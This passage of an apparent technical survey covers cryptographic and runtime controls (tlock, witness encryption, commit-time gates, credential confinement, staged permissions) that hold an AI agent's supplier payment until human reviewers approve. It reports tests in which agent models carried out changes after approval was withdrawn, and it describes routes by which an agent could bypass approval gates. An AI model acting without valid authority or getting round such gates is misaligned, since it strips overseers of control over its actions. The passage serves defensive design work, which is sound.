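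An attacker who controls one node and silences ten others can get a round's key before anyone else. The 11 honest nodes still online send him their partial signatures, one short of the threshold, and he adds his own to reach it. He can then read what people have sealed to that round while everyone else waits for him to publish. The public can see that the round is late, but not that he already has the key.

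Gailly and colleagues, writing in 2023, reported that the main network had run without interruption since its launch in August 2020. The League's test networks have been less reliable. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) reports that three of them stopped for about 45 minutes after a series of bugs. On quicknet, a stoppage of that length would leave 900 rounds unsigned. Its settings allow the members to catch up at one round every 2 seconds, but new rounds fall due every 3 seconds, so clearing the backlog would take another 90 minutes, a delay that a supplier can tolerate.

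Ciphertexts can become permanently unreadable if the committee's members retire the network. In March 2023 the League launched fastnet, the first main network to support tlock, and within months outside developers found that its signatures did not comply with a forthcoming technical standard. The members voted to replace it with quicknet and shut it down. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, warned that nobody would be able to open a ciphertext dated after the closure, because the members would delete their key shares. He could not warn affected users directly, because anyone can encrypt without telling the League and it does not know who its users are. The League also planned to shrink fastnet's committee before the closure, from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8, so fewer members would need to collude to open the remaining ciphertexts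 early.

The closure at least came with public notice and time to move. Romailler first announced it for December 2023, and drand later gave users until 31 October 2024. A company using 48-hour seals could switch networks in that time without losing anything. But someone who had sealed a document for ten years would have to seal the original again, which is possible only if they still have it.

### Compared with a puzzle

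| | Time-lock puzzle | tlock |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48 hours on the machine the sender assumed, about 3 hours on Cryptophage's chip | Within seconds of the chosen time while the network runs |
| Energy | One processor core running for 48 hours per order | About a millisecond of computing to recover the key |
| Trust | Nobody, once the sender has erased the factors, but no one may have much faster hardware or a shortcut | Fewer than a threshold of members collude or lose their shares to a thief |
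| Recovery | Anyone with a copy can start the computation again | Nobody can open the order if the members stop signing for good |

The millisecond figure comes from tests by Gailly and colleagues, whose faster program recovered about 1,000 keys a second on a desktop processor. The League's own work does not grow with the number of orders, because one signature opens everything sealed to that round.

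For a two-day review, tlock is the better choice on most counts. Its main drawback is that it depends on other people, and a company worried about this can split the key between a tlock seal and a puzzle. If committee members colluded, the agent would still have to do the puzzle's squarings, but the company would again have to pay for that computation.

### No way to call it back

Gailly and colleagues state in their definition of timelock encryption that once the date has passed, even the person who encrypted the message cannot prevent anyone from decrypting it. This suits a sealed-bid auction, where a bidder who regrets his offer must not be able to keep it shut. But it makes tlock, like a puzzle, a poor review gate by itself, because a controller who discovers a forgery has no key to withhold. The League would not skip Wednesday's round for her, because everyone else who uses that round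 would have to wait too. She could delete the ciphertext, but only if she can reach every copy, including the agent's.

As with a puzzle, she has to take away the agent's means of paying before the order opens. Gailly and colleagues suggest a similar method for transferring assets, in which the owner seals the private keys until a future date and moves the funds elsewhere before then if the transfer turns out to be unnecessary.

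Gailly and colleagues also sketch a committee that signs a description of a condition instead of a round number. Their example combines a date with an amount of money in a fund, but the condition could also be that 48 hours have passed and the controller has approved this order. An order she never approved would then stay sealed. However, the members would have to check each condition before signing, so they could no longer sign without knowing what people use their signatures for.

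## Encryption that opens only when reviewers sign

A timelock seal opens on Wednesday whatever the controller has found, and the League of Entropy does not check her verdict. The company can instead seal the order so that its own reviewers' signatures on an approval act as the key. An order they never approve then stays sealed, and nobody outside the company has to judge it.

*McFly* (Döttling, Hanzlik and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that can do this, called signature-based witness encryption. In cryptography, a witness is data that proves a statement. The sender chooses a statement, a list of public keys and a threshold, and anyone who later obtains enough signatures on that exact statement can decrypt. In the supplier example, the statement is the word "approve" followed by the hash of the payment order. The reviewers are the controller, the treasurer and an internal auditor, and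 signatures from any two are enough.

### Signatures that unmask shares

The mathematics resembles tlock's, where a signature on a round number removes a mask. The League's members had to generate one signing key together and each hold a share of it, whereas here each reviewer makes their own key pair. The sender splits the encryption key for this one order into shares and masks each share so that only one particular reviewer's signature can unmask it.

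Suppose the order's key is 7 and the sender splits it into the shares 10, 13 and 16, any two of which recover it. The reviewers' private keys are 3, 5 and 6. As in the tlock example, *G* is 2, so their public keys are 6, 10 and 12. The statement hashes to 5. The sender picks *r* = 4, publishes *U* = 8, and multiplies each public key by 4 and by 5 to get the masks 120, 200 and 240. She adds each mask to the matching share and publishes the sums, 130, 213 and 256.

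The controller signs by multiplying 3 by 5, which gives 15. Anyone can then compute 8 × 15 = 120 and subtract it from 130 to get 10. The treasurer's signature is 25, so the same steps turn 213 into 13. The line through (1, 10) and (2, 13) crosses the vertical axis at 7. The real scheme uses curve points and a pairing, as tlock does.

The signers need not know that a ciphertext exists. Avitabile, Döttling and colleagues (2024), in *Signature-based Witness Encryption with Compact Ciphertext*, contrast this with threshold encryption, in which the recipient has to ask the key holders to process each ciphertext. The risk is that a signature the controller makes for another purpose also opens any file encrypted to the same statement. She should keep a separate key for approvals and sign only statements that include the hash of one order.

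The order should also contain a long random number. Without one, two identical monthly payments would have the same hash, and last month's signatures would open this month's order. An agent that saw the hash and knew everything in the order except an eight-digit account number could also find that number by trying all 100 million possibilities, which would take under two minutes at a million hashes a second.

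### Speed, size and more general conditions

On a laptop, Döttling and colleagues took 9.8 seconds to encrypt a 381-bit message to a committee of 500 and 14.8 seconds to decrypt it. With 2,000 members, the times rose to 58 and 218 seconds. The ciphertext grows with the committee because it contains a masked share for every key, so a ciphertext for three reviewers needs only three shares. Döttling and colleagues designed the scheme for blockchain committees. On Ethereum, users can seal a message at most 12.8 minutes ahead, or 27 hours with another type of committee, because later committees are still unknown. This limit doesn't apply to a company that already knows its reviewers' keys.

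*Threshold Encryption with Silent Setup*, by Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, presents a considerably more efficient scheme. Encryption takes less than 7 milliseconds for a committee of any size, and the ciphertext is 768 bytes. Combining the answers of 1,024 members takes about 200 milliseconds. The scheme requires someone to generate a set of public parameters honestly, and its security proof holds only in a restricted model of computation. Members sign a random label, so the company would have to replace that label with its approval statement. Avitabile and colleagues avoid the public parameters and still keep the ciphertext small, but they rely on a method of scrambling programs that requires far too much computation to be practical.

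General witness encryption, introduced by Garg, Gentry, Sahai and Waters in 2013, works for any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly. A single ciphertext could then require both Wednesday's signature from the League and an amount below some limit. *Decentralized Privacy-preserving Timed Execution in Blockchain-based Smart Contract Platforms* (2019) still cited an estimate of 2<sup>100</sup> seconds for decryption, about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years. *Praxis* (Tse, Vanjani and Vesely, 2026) reduces this to seconds on a laptop for someone who has the proof. Each ciphertext takes up 7.88 GiB, so a week of fifty orders would need over 400 gigabytes. The scheme also depends on an honest setup, since anyone who kept the secret random numbers from it could decrypt everything. For two signatures out of three, the specialized schemes are clearly the better choice.

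The original definition of witness encryption guarantees secrecy only when the statement is false. Here the statement is that a valid signature on "approve" exists, which is true as soon as the controller has a key, even if she never computes the signature. The guarantee therefore never applies. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) notes that the definition deliberately leaves out true statements whose witness nobody knows. Stronger definitions cover this case. *Praxis* meets one under which anyone who can learn something about the message can also produce a witness, which here would mean forging signatures. Döttling and colleagues likewise require secrecy against anyone who has too few signatures.

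### Splitting the key between the clock and the reviewers

An order sealed only to approval would open as soon as two reviewers signed, even if the wait had not ended. To enforce the wait as well, the sender splits the key *K* into two parts with *K* = *K*<sub>1</sub> xor *K*<sub>2</sub>. Xor compares two binary strings digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If *K* is 1011 and the sender picks 0110 at random as *K*<sub>1</sub>, then *K*<sub>2</sub> is 1101, and the xor of the two parts is 1011 again. Either part alone reveals nothing about *K*, because every value of *K* remains equally likely.

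1. The sender adds a random number to the order, computes the hash, and encrypts the order with *K*.
2. She seals *K*<sub>1</sub> with tlock to round 32,853,412, which is due on Wednesday at 9:00.
3. She seals *K*<sub>2</sub> to any two of the three reviewers' signatures on "approve" and the hash.
4. She gives the reviewers a readable copy and the agent the encrypted files, then erases the keys and the random numbers she used for sealing.

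| | Fewer than two approvals | Two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Before Wednesday at 9:00 | Both parts stay sealed | *K*<sub>2</sub> is open, but *K*<sub>1</sub> stays sealed |
| From Wednesday at 9:00 | *K*<sub>1</sub> is open, but *K*<sub>2</sub> stays sealed | The agent recovers *K* and reads the order |

If two reviewers sign on Monday at noon, the agent still has to wait until Wednesday. However, the controller cannot revoke her signature once the agent has it, so the reviewers should not release their signatures until the window ends.

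If the reviewers discover a forgery, they don't sign, and the order stays encrypted after Wednesday. It also stays encrypted if they never respond, but two reviewers could still open it by signing a year later. To make a refusal final, each reviewer can use a new key pair for every order and destroy the private key after refusing. Once two of the three have done so, nobody can produce the two signatures needed to open the order.

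Locks with two conditions already exist. *Anonymous Auction Protocol Based on Time-Released Encryption atop Consortium Blockchain* (2019) describes timed-release encryption that opens only with both the recipient's private key and a time server's signature. The combined lock adds the reviewers' verdict as a further condition.

### Why a ciphertext cannot test for a veto

A company might prefer release unless vetoed, so that the supplier gets paid even if all three reviewers are ill. A fixed ciphertext alone cannot enforce this rule, because a new signature can only add to what the agent is able to compute. If the order is to open on Wednesday when nobody has signed a veto, the ciphertext and the League's signature must be enough to open it. The agent still has both if the controller signed a veto on Tuesday, so it can leave the veto out of the computation and open the order anyway.

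Requiring a proof that no veto exists does not help either, because a valid veto signature also exists as a number whether or not the controller has computed it. Someone therefore has to observe whether she has issued it.

In *Revocable Quantum Timed-Release Encryption*, Unruh studied a related problem: how a recipient can return a timed ciphertext before it opens and provably lose access to it. He calls this "trivially impossible classically", since anyone can keep a copy of ordinary data, but shows that it is possible with quantum states, which nobody can copy. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) extends the idea to any timed-release scheme that withstands quantum attacks. The agent may still refuse to return the ciphertext.

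With ordinary data, someone must hold back part of the key until the deadline and then check for a veto. For example, the sender could encrypt *K*<sub>2</sub> so that it opens only when two of three servers sign "no veto by Wednesday 9:00" together with the order's hash. If the reviewers stay silent, the servers release the order, but if the servers fail, the order stays encrypted.

*Send Message to the Future?* (Li, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) describes a network of live key holders who publish their shares through a smart contract once a condition is met. Li and colleagues built it for release dates and explain how it could serve other conditions. In some earlier schemes, a dishonest client could publish false hashes of the shares, so that honest holders appeared to be cheating and lost money. In this design, anyone can verify the revealed shares without trusting the client. The prototype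 processed more than 1,000 transactions on a test network.

### Key servers with a written policy

A key server that applies a written policy achieves the same result more simply. Seal, which Mysten Labs launched on the Sui blockchain, works this way. The policy is a small program on the blockchain that the servers run whenever someone requests a key. It can check a date, an approval, or whether the blockchain records a veto. According to Sui, one operator can hold a server's master key, or committee members can each hold part of it.

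Sui's *Example Patterns* includes a time lock with a variant that lets an authorized party postpone the unlock time before it arrives. If that party discovered the forgery on Tuesday, it could effectively veto decryption by moving the unlock time to 2126.

However, a late veto may fail. Sui's *Using Seal* warns that servers run the policy against a local copy of the blockchain, which may be out of date. If the controller vetoes two seconds before 9:00 and the servers have not yet received the change, they may release the key at 9:00. The company can avoid this by accepting vetoes only until 8:50 and releasing the key at 9:00.

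The operators can also break their own policy or have the master key stolen. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) raises the same concern about hardware modules that sign only after several people have approved, because an attacker who gains use of the complete key can bypass all the approvers. Requiring answers from several independent servers reduces this risk but makes outages more likely to matter. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that when a policy service is one of several signers, requiring its signature makes payments depend on the service being online, while making its signature optional makes the policy only advisory.

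### Opening early

The company may need to pay sooner than planned. Döttling and colleagues mention an older construction, timed commitments, which the sender can open whenever she likes. If she refuses, the recipient can force one open with a long computation. A sender who keeps *K* can also open the combined lock early, but keeping *K* carries the same risk as keeping a puzzle's factors.

A safer override is to encrypt a second copy of *K* so that it opens only when all three reviewers have signed "release early" and the order's hash. Early release then needs more people than ordinary approval, and nobody has to store *K* in the meantime. If all three reviewers collude, the wait offers no protection. The override can only speed up a payment, not stop one.

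### Dishonest reviewers, wrong texts and leaked copies

Any two of the three reviewers can approve a forgery, and if any two lose their keys, the sealed order can never be opened. The scheme by Garg and colleagues lets the sender choose the threshold for each ciphertext. Lost keys do little harm in a 48-hour review, because the company still has the original and can seal it again.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a rule that requires several human signatures for decisions about halted AI agents, and its software rejected all 1,000 attempts to count the same key twice. Such a check counts keys, so it would not detect one person signing with two registered keys. In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) proposed a way for the police to unlock phones that makes collusion harder. Each phone secretly picks other phones at random,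 and the police must physically find enough of them to collect the signatures. A company with ten qualified people could similarly draw three at random for each order, though an attacker might still approach all ten.

Reviewers have to read the order to judge it, so any one of them can pass it to the agent without signing, however many signatures are required. The agent could also read the order if it got the sender's original or the key. Sui's *Security Best Practices* warns that anyone who obtains a leaked key can read the data.

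A dishonest sender could also show reviewers a genuine order and encrypt a forged one to the same statement. Or he could choose shares that don't lie on one line. With shares of 10, 13 and 20, the controller and the treasurer would recover 7, but the controller and the auditor would recover 5. Döttling and colleagues include proofs that the result does not depend on who signs. The payment system catches both tricks by computing the hash of the opened order and refusing to pay unless the reviewers signed that hash.

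The reviewers also need to see the right text on their screens. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined software that asks for approval before an AI agent acts. The action could change after approval in four of the eight systems where they could measure this. In their own design, a gateway that the agent cannot reach uses the stored action to prepare the text shown on the reviewer's phone, and the phone signs that action's hash.

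Encryption does little to hide a routine plan, because the agent may be able to infer what the sealed file contains. It may know from the invoices that $250,000 is due and from past months that somebody will tell it to pay. *AgentCrypt* (2025) describes a similar leak, in which a user who isn't allowed to see Charlie's salary asks an agent to give Alice's salary only if Charlie's meets some condition. The reply then reveals something about Charlie's salary. Encryption works best for content that the agent cannot infer, such as a new account number or a randomly generated payment credential.

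### Use with AI agents

Nobody appears to have used signature-based witness encryption, general witness encryption or the combined lock to keep an instruction from an AI agent until a review is complete. Döttling and colleagues designed their scheme for uses such as sealed-bid auctions and blockchain trading, and Garg and colleagues also discuss trading. Policy-driven key servers have been used with an AI product, though not to enforce a review. Mysten Labs names Lockin Bot, an AI sales assistant for Telegram, as a user of Seal, which the assistant uses to keep conversations private.

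Developers have mainly used signatures to give AI agents permission to act. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an agent can request a signature on, for example, a software change from a key held in hardware. Unless someone has already approved the hash of that exact change, the request is blocked if an operator doesn't approve it before the session times out. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a company's reporting process in which agents propose actions but cannot produce signatures or release signed documents. In *CapSeal* (2026), a separate program uses passwords and keys on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives them. These designs control what the agent can do with its instructions but let it read them immediately.

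## Holding an agent's action until approval is checked at execution

An agent that reads its order on Monday can start work at once, so the approval check has to come between the agent's requests and their effects. The agent may look up invoices, draft the new bank details and request the payment, but nothing takes effect until a gate confirms, at the commit point, that a valid approval covers it. This method needs little cryptography but depends heavily on the software that carries out the agent's requests.

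### One payment through a staged runtime

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this idea to an agent's entire task. Their program intercepts each request that the agent makes to a tool. The supplier payment would go through it in five steps:

1. The agent asks to change the bank details and then to pay. Cordon intercepts both requests when the account number and the amount are fixed but nothing has happened yet.
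2. Cordon changes the bank details in a shadow copy of the records. If the agent reads the record again, it gets the new account number, while every other program still gets the old one.
3. Cordon cannot undo a payment, so it places the payment in an outbox, a list of outward actions awaiting release. The entry includes the recipient, the content and the earlier data that led to it.
4. The controller reviews the pending action. Her approval covers only that action, that recipient and a limited period.
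5. Cordon checks the whole task against the user's current instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. If everything passes, it copies the shadow changes into the real records and releases the payment. Otherwise it discards both.

The 48-hour wait would be one more condition in the last step. The prototype makes shadow copies of files, so a supplier database would need similar support. With it, the new account could not go live before the review ends.

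Cordon also records which data each step used. A check of the payment request alone would find a known supplier and a plausible amount, but Cordon's record would show that the account number came from an outside message. One of Cordon's rules forbids sensitive changes based on untrusted input unless the current instructions, permissions and rules allow them.

Before the last step, Cordon writes a list of the pending changes. If the server crashes during that step, Cordon finishes the local changes if the staged files still match the list, and reverts them if not. The payment is harder to recover, because a crash just after sending it may leave no record of whether the bank received it, and a second attempt could send another $250,000. Cordon resends the payment only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. It also attaches a unique number called an idempotency key. A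 bank that supports these keys can recognize a repeated request and return the first result instead of paying again.

Holding every action this way would overwhelm the reviewer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that lets an agent act without asking if the system can undo the effect or has limited in advance how far the effect can reach. Otherwise, the agent must first discuss the request with a separate reviewer, which may find a safer way to do the same work. If the reviewer doesn't find one, a human decides. Looking up invoices would need no review under this scheme, but making the payment would.

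### What staging stops and what it costs

Chen and colleagues built 45 test workflows in which an unprotected agent carried out a harmful action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit point. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. In one workflow, the agent ran a helper command that looked routine but altered a file controlling remote logins. The altered copy appeared among the staged changes while the real file was still intact.

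The team built the stand-ins and designed these workflows around five kinds of risk that may become apparent only across several steps. The result is good evidence that staging works as intended on such risks, but it does not show how often staging would prevent harm in ordinary use. On samples from two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the reviewer approved everything, and fell to 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected risky actions, because those tasks ended sooner. The agents also used 24% to 28% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Undoing a failed step took about four milliseconds. The added time would be negligible for a company that already plans to wait 48 hours.

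### Keeping the credential with the gate

Staging a payment achieves nothing if the agent can pay by another route. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents have made this problem worse. In the past, the person who approved a change to a shared codebase usually held the credential for making it, so the same person approved the change and made it. Now the agent's process may hold the credential while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can make the change without her approval. The paper adds that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials.

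Credential confinement removes that route, and Bindschaedler and colleagues describe three ways to achieve it, which a company can combine. The system can create a short-lived token for one transaction, one step and one approved text, and give it only to the gate. The company's network can block the agent from the bank, so that every request must pass through a program that checks approvals. Or the agent can run in a sandbox that contains no credential and has a single channel for requesting the action.

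The gate also needs something better to check than a log entry reading "Alice approved", which does not identify what she approved. In the guarded-commit design, each decision goes into a ledger, a record to which the system can add but which it cannot rewrite. The entry includes the evidence that the reviewer had in front of her. The gate pays only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that actually ran include the approval required for that path. If changed accounts need the controller's approval and unchanged ones need only a clerk's, a clerk's approval does not cover the new account.
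2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the company's rules, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The payment order has the same hash as the one approved. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger entry includes hashes of the original, the edit and the result.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, the system has confirmed that it applies here and has written a new entry for this payment.

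Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this design by converting 271,035 public records of past reviews into ledger entries: 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages and 1,447 writing suggestions. Wherever a record contained the reviewed text, they could reproduce the text's hash. They also tested the path check on 999 artificial plans, and it made no mistakes. But the public records contain no reviewer credentials, and the team did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The study shows that the necessary records can exist, but not that the gate would withstand an agent trying to get round it.

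The records show the danger of skipping reviews. One automatic rule let short, apparently low-risk translations through without a reviewer. In about 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the human reviewer had originally decided differently from the rule. Every payment to a new account should get a fresh decision.

The second condition is a problem when the wait is long. A transaction that begins on Monday would check Wednesday's payment against Monday's rules, even if the company had tightened them on Tuesday.

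### Approvals that do not fit the action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its repair) for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. One product's approval screen, for example, left out some of a command's arguments, and the repair was to show the complete command. In the other 5, the facts changed after the approval, but the approval remained in effect. For example, a script could change between approval and execution, so the developers made the program compare it with a snapshot from the time of approval. Because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they illustrate what can go wrong but can't establish how common these failures are.

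Most of the repairs check a single fact at execution. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule, commit-time authorization, which requires an effect to have at least one complete and current justification at the commit point. It has five parts.

| Part | In the supplier payment | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The controller's approval of this payment | She withdraws it on Tuesday |
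| Premises | The facts she relied on, such as the supplier's record and good standing | The company blocklists the supplier |
| Dependencies | Steps that must finish first, such as the 48-hour wait | The wait is not over |
| Binding | A match between the approved order and the request, including payee and amount | The request contains another account number |
| Eligibility | Permission for this run of the workflow to act | The company cancels the run and starts another |

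Checking that each part is valid is not enough, because the parts may come from different approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent is supposed to update a ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket changes to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| Question | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | The two combined |
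|---|---|---|---|
| Is the grant still live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Does it apply to version 8? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Is the update authorized? | No | No | It passes if the gate checks each part separately |

The same could happen to the supplier payment if the order takes the account number from the supplier's record. The controller approves the payment while the old account is on file. After the record changes, the treasurer approves it with the new account, then calls the supplier and withdraws his approval. A gate that checked only for a live approval and a match with the current record would find both, although the only live approval is the controller's, for the old account, and nobody still approves payment to the new one.

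To prevent this, each statement about an approval must include that approval's identifier, and the gate accepts only statements with the same identifier. In a test of this case, the gate accepted the combined approval without the identifier check and refused it with the check. The check works only if identifiers are unique and issuers are honest. Santos-Grueiro found pooling only in cases constructed for the study, not in the 17 advisories.

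An out-of-date approval does not block an action that has another valid approval. If the treasurer gives a new, complete approval for the current record, the payment can go ahead even though the controller's earlier approval is out of date.

### When a strict check refuses too much

A simple way to detect changed facts is to give each record a version number and refuse an approval if the number has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that harmless updates also change the number. In their example, a routine audit update and a failed validation both change the version of a data snapshot, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to use. Similarly, if someone corrects the supplier's postal address on Tuesday, the controller's approval should probably remain valid. The gate can allow this by checking only the fields that matter,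 such as the account number and the supplier's standing, but the company then has to list all of those fields.

In the supplier task, the first action also changes the record on which the second depends. Santos-Grueiro observed this pattern in a test where all five models sent two updates together, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first update moved the record to version 8, so the gate refused the second. In the same way, an approval to pay the supplier could lapse as soon as the agent enters the approved bank details. The controller can avoid this by approving the payment for the record as it will stand after the change, or by approving both actions as one transaction.

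### Effects that the request does not mention

An approved request can have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, and the trigger creates a notification. The database reports success, but the approval covered only the change to the invoice.

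Their program, EffectMatch, compares the changes that an action actually makes with a list that the application approved in advance. How much this helps depends on the system receiving the action:

- Some systems can hold the completed change for inspection. EffectMatch can then cancel the whole change if it finds anything extra.
- Others act as soon as they receive a request, but EffectMatch can control every request and prevent duplicates. It has to check the result afterwards.
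- With the rest, EffectMatch can only restrict the requests it sends and examine whatever evidence is available later. It cannot undo the effect, but it can stop the next step from starting.

A bank that accepts draft payments for later release could belong to the first group. If a bank pays immediately, the gate has to catch every problem before the payment is sent.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct result for each of 12 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks in advance and introduced faults such as missing or altered changes. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 correct ones. In separate database tests, a rule that examined only the text of each command let through all 27 faults that were not visible in that text. Because the faults were artificial, the tests show what each method can detect but not how often such faults occur.

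Sometimes the missing information is a consequence of the action. *Authorization Closure Graph (2026)* describes a booking that would forfeit $152, an amount that does not appear in the request. The design requires approval of both the booking and the forfeiture.

### How agents respond when an approval lapses

An agent could in principle notice that its approval has lapsed and stop without a gate. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. Each model had instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition it depended on. The models received either no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without authority when no gate stopped them.

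| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. When the models received no signal, some failures were unavoidable because they could not detect a withdrawn approval. But they also missed many changes that their ordinary tools would have revealed. The status tool helped only if the models used it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12. Notices worked much better, though 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the final request before a notice could arrive.

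In a second experiment, the agents fixed two software bugs and published the result. The release owner withdrew approval for the production system after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice, for 12 runs. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code, all 12 unauthorized releases went out, and the code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the approval, no unauthorized releases went out. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent followed its instructions to publish to a separate test environment, which had its own approval. In the other run, it stopped. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

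Ordinary measures of success can miss changes that an agent makes after losing approval. On three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, the official scoring program gave full credit to all 13 such changes because it checked only the final database, which was exactly as the task required.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an action for approval and then run it without rechecking the facts. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts or withdrew the approval during this pause. In the 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain's normal process carried out all 28 pending writes. With the added gate, the system refused the same 28. The model had no turn between the change and the action, so neither better instructions nor a notice could have stopped the writes, and even an agent that always obeys notices needs a gate.

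### Checking and paying in one step

If the gate checks the approval and pays a second later, the controller may withdraw her approval in between. Santos-Grueiro tested a process that rechecked the approval shortly before the write. It caught earlier withdrawals, but in all 15 runs in which the withdrawal came just after the recheck, the write went ahead. The check and the action have to be a single step that nothing can interrupt. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents (2026)* similarly requires that the system check a single-use permit, use it up and carry out the action in one transaction, or that the recipient redeem the permit before acting.

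This is straightforward when one database contains both the approval and the thing to be changed. But in the supplier example, the company has the approval and the bank makes the payment. For separate systems, Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact action that expires after a short time. The company's approval service would issue it, and the bank would use it up in the same step as the payment. If the bank cannot check reservations, the company's own payment gateway has to make the final check just before sending the payment, which leaves a small gap between the check and the payment.

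A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is revoked. In one test, the system issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, valid until tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the reservation still worked. If the company issued a reservation on Monday for use on Wednesday and the controller withdrew approval on Tuesday, the payment could still go through. The company should issue the reservation only when the review window ends, and for no longer than the payment needs. On cloud machines, all writes to separate records succeeded with a one-second limit, but 3% to 5% failed with a limit of a tenth of a second.

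Withdrawing a permission also needs a clear deadline. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens (2026)* describes a permission that moves from issued to prepared to committed. The owner can revoke it only while it is in the issued state, and execution cannot begin once it is revoked. After the permission is prepared, the system goes on to complete the action, retrying with the same idempotency key if there is a crash.

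These checks take little time. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, accounted for less than one millisecond on average of a process that took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Its approval check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that enforced the same rules. A payment system that performs all the checks itself is equally safe, so a company does not need CommitGate.

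### Outside the guarantee

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that in a model of the system every effect has a complete, valid justification at the commit point. The proof assumes honest issuers, a complete policy and no way to bypass the gate.

An attacker who takes over the approval service can issue an approval that passes every check. Requiring signatures from two reviewers whose keys are on separate devices makes this harder, if the gate verifies the signatures itself. The ledger in the guarded-commit design has the same weakness, because Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that the service writing to it is honest.

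A policy can also omit a fact that matters. If the company forgets to list the supplier's standing among the premises, the gate will allow a payment to a blocklisted supplier even though every check succeeds. The gate cannot detect the omission, so someone has to notice it before the company can add the missing fact. The gate also cannot verify that the controller judged the message correctly.

The gate cannot control the effects of tools that bypass it, such as a plugin that the runtime cannot observe. Cordon blocks such tools or records that they crossed the boundary, but recording a payment does not reverse it. Confining the credential closes the payment route, but each new tool the company connects may open another.

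The guarantee also does not cover information the agent has already disclosed, for instance by sending the supplier's new account number to an outside checking service on Monday. To prevent this disclosure, the company has to hold the outgoing query as well as the payment.

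## Staged permissions: granting authority in steps that expire

A gate at the commit point has to catch every payment the agent can request. The company can also withhold the authority to pay until a review is complete, then grant it briefly. This is a staged permission, granted in steps, each with its own condition, scope and expiry. When the controller approves an action, she agrees to one payment, but a permission lets the agent do anything it covers until it expires, including things she did not think of. For example, an agent given the payments editor role for an hour might be able to pay anyone during that time.

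Agents usually start with more authority than they need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials from the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task and requiring explicit authorization for anything more.

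### From request to expiry

Cloud providers already sell this as just-in-time elevation, mostly for human administrators. In the service that Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes, an administrator first decides who may ask for which roles, for how long, and who must approve. If the company's payment system ran on Google Cloud, the agent would get its authority as follows:

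1. **Request.** The agent asks for the role that can change supplier records and send payments. It has its own identity, so the request does not appear to come from an employee.
2. **Justification.** It gives a reason, such as the invoice number.
3. **Approval.** The company can require two levels of approval, one after the other, with up to five approvals at each. The controller could decide first and the treasurer second.
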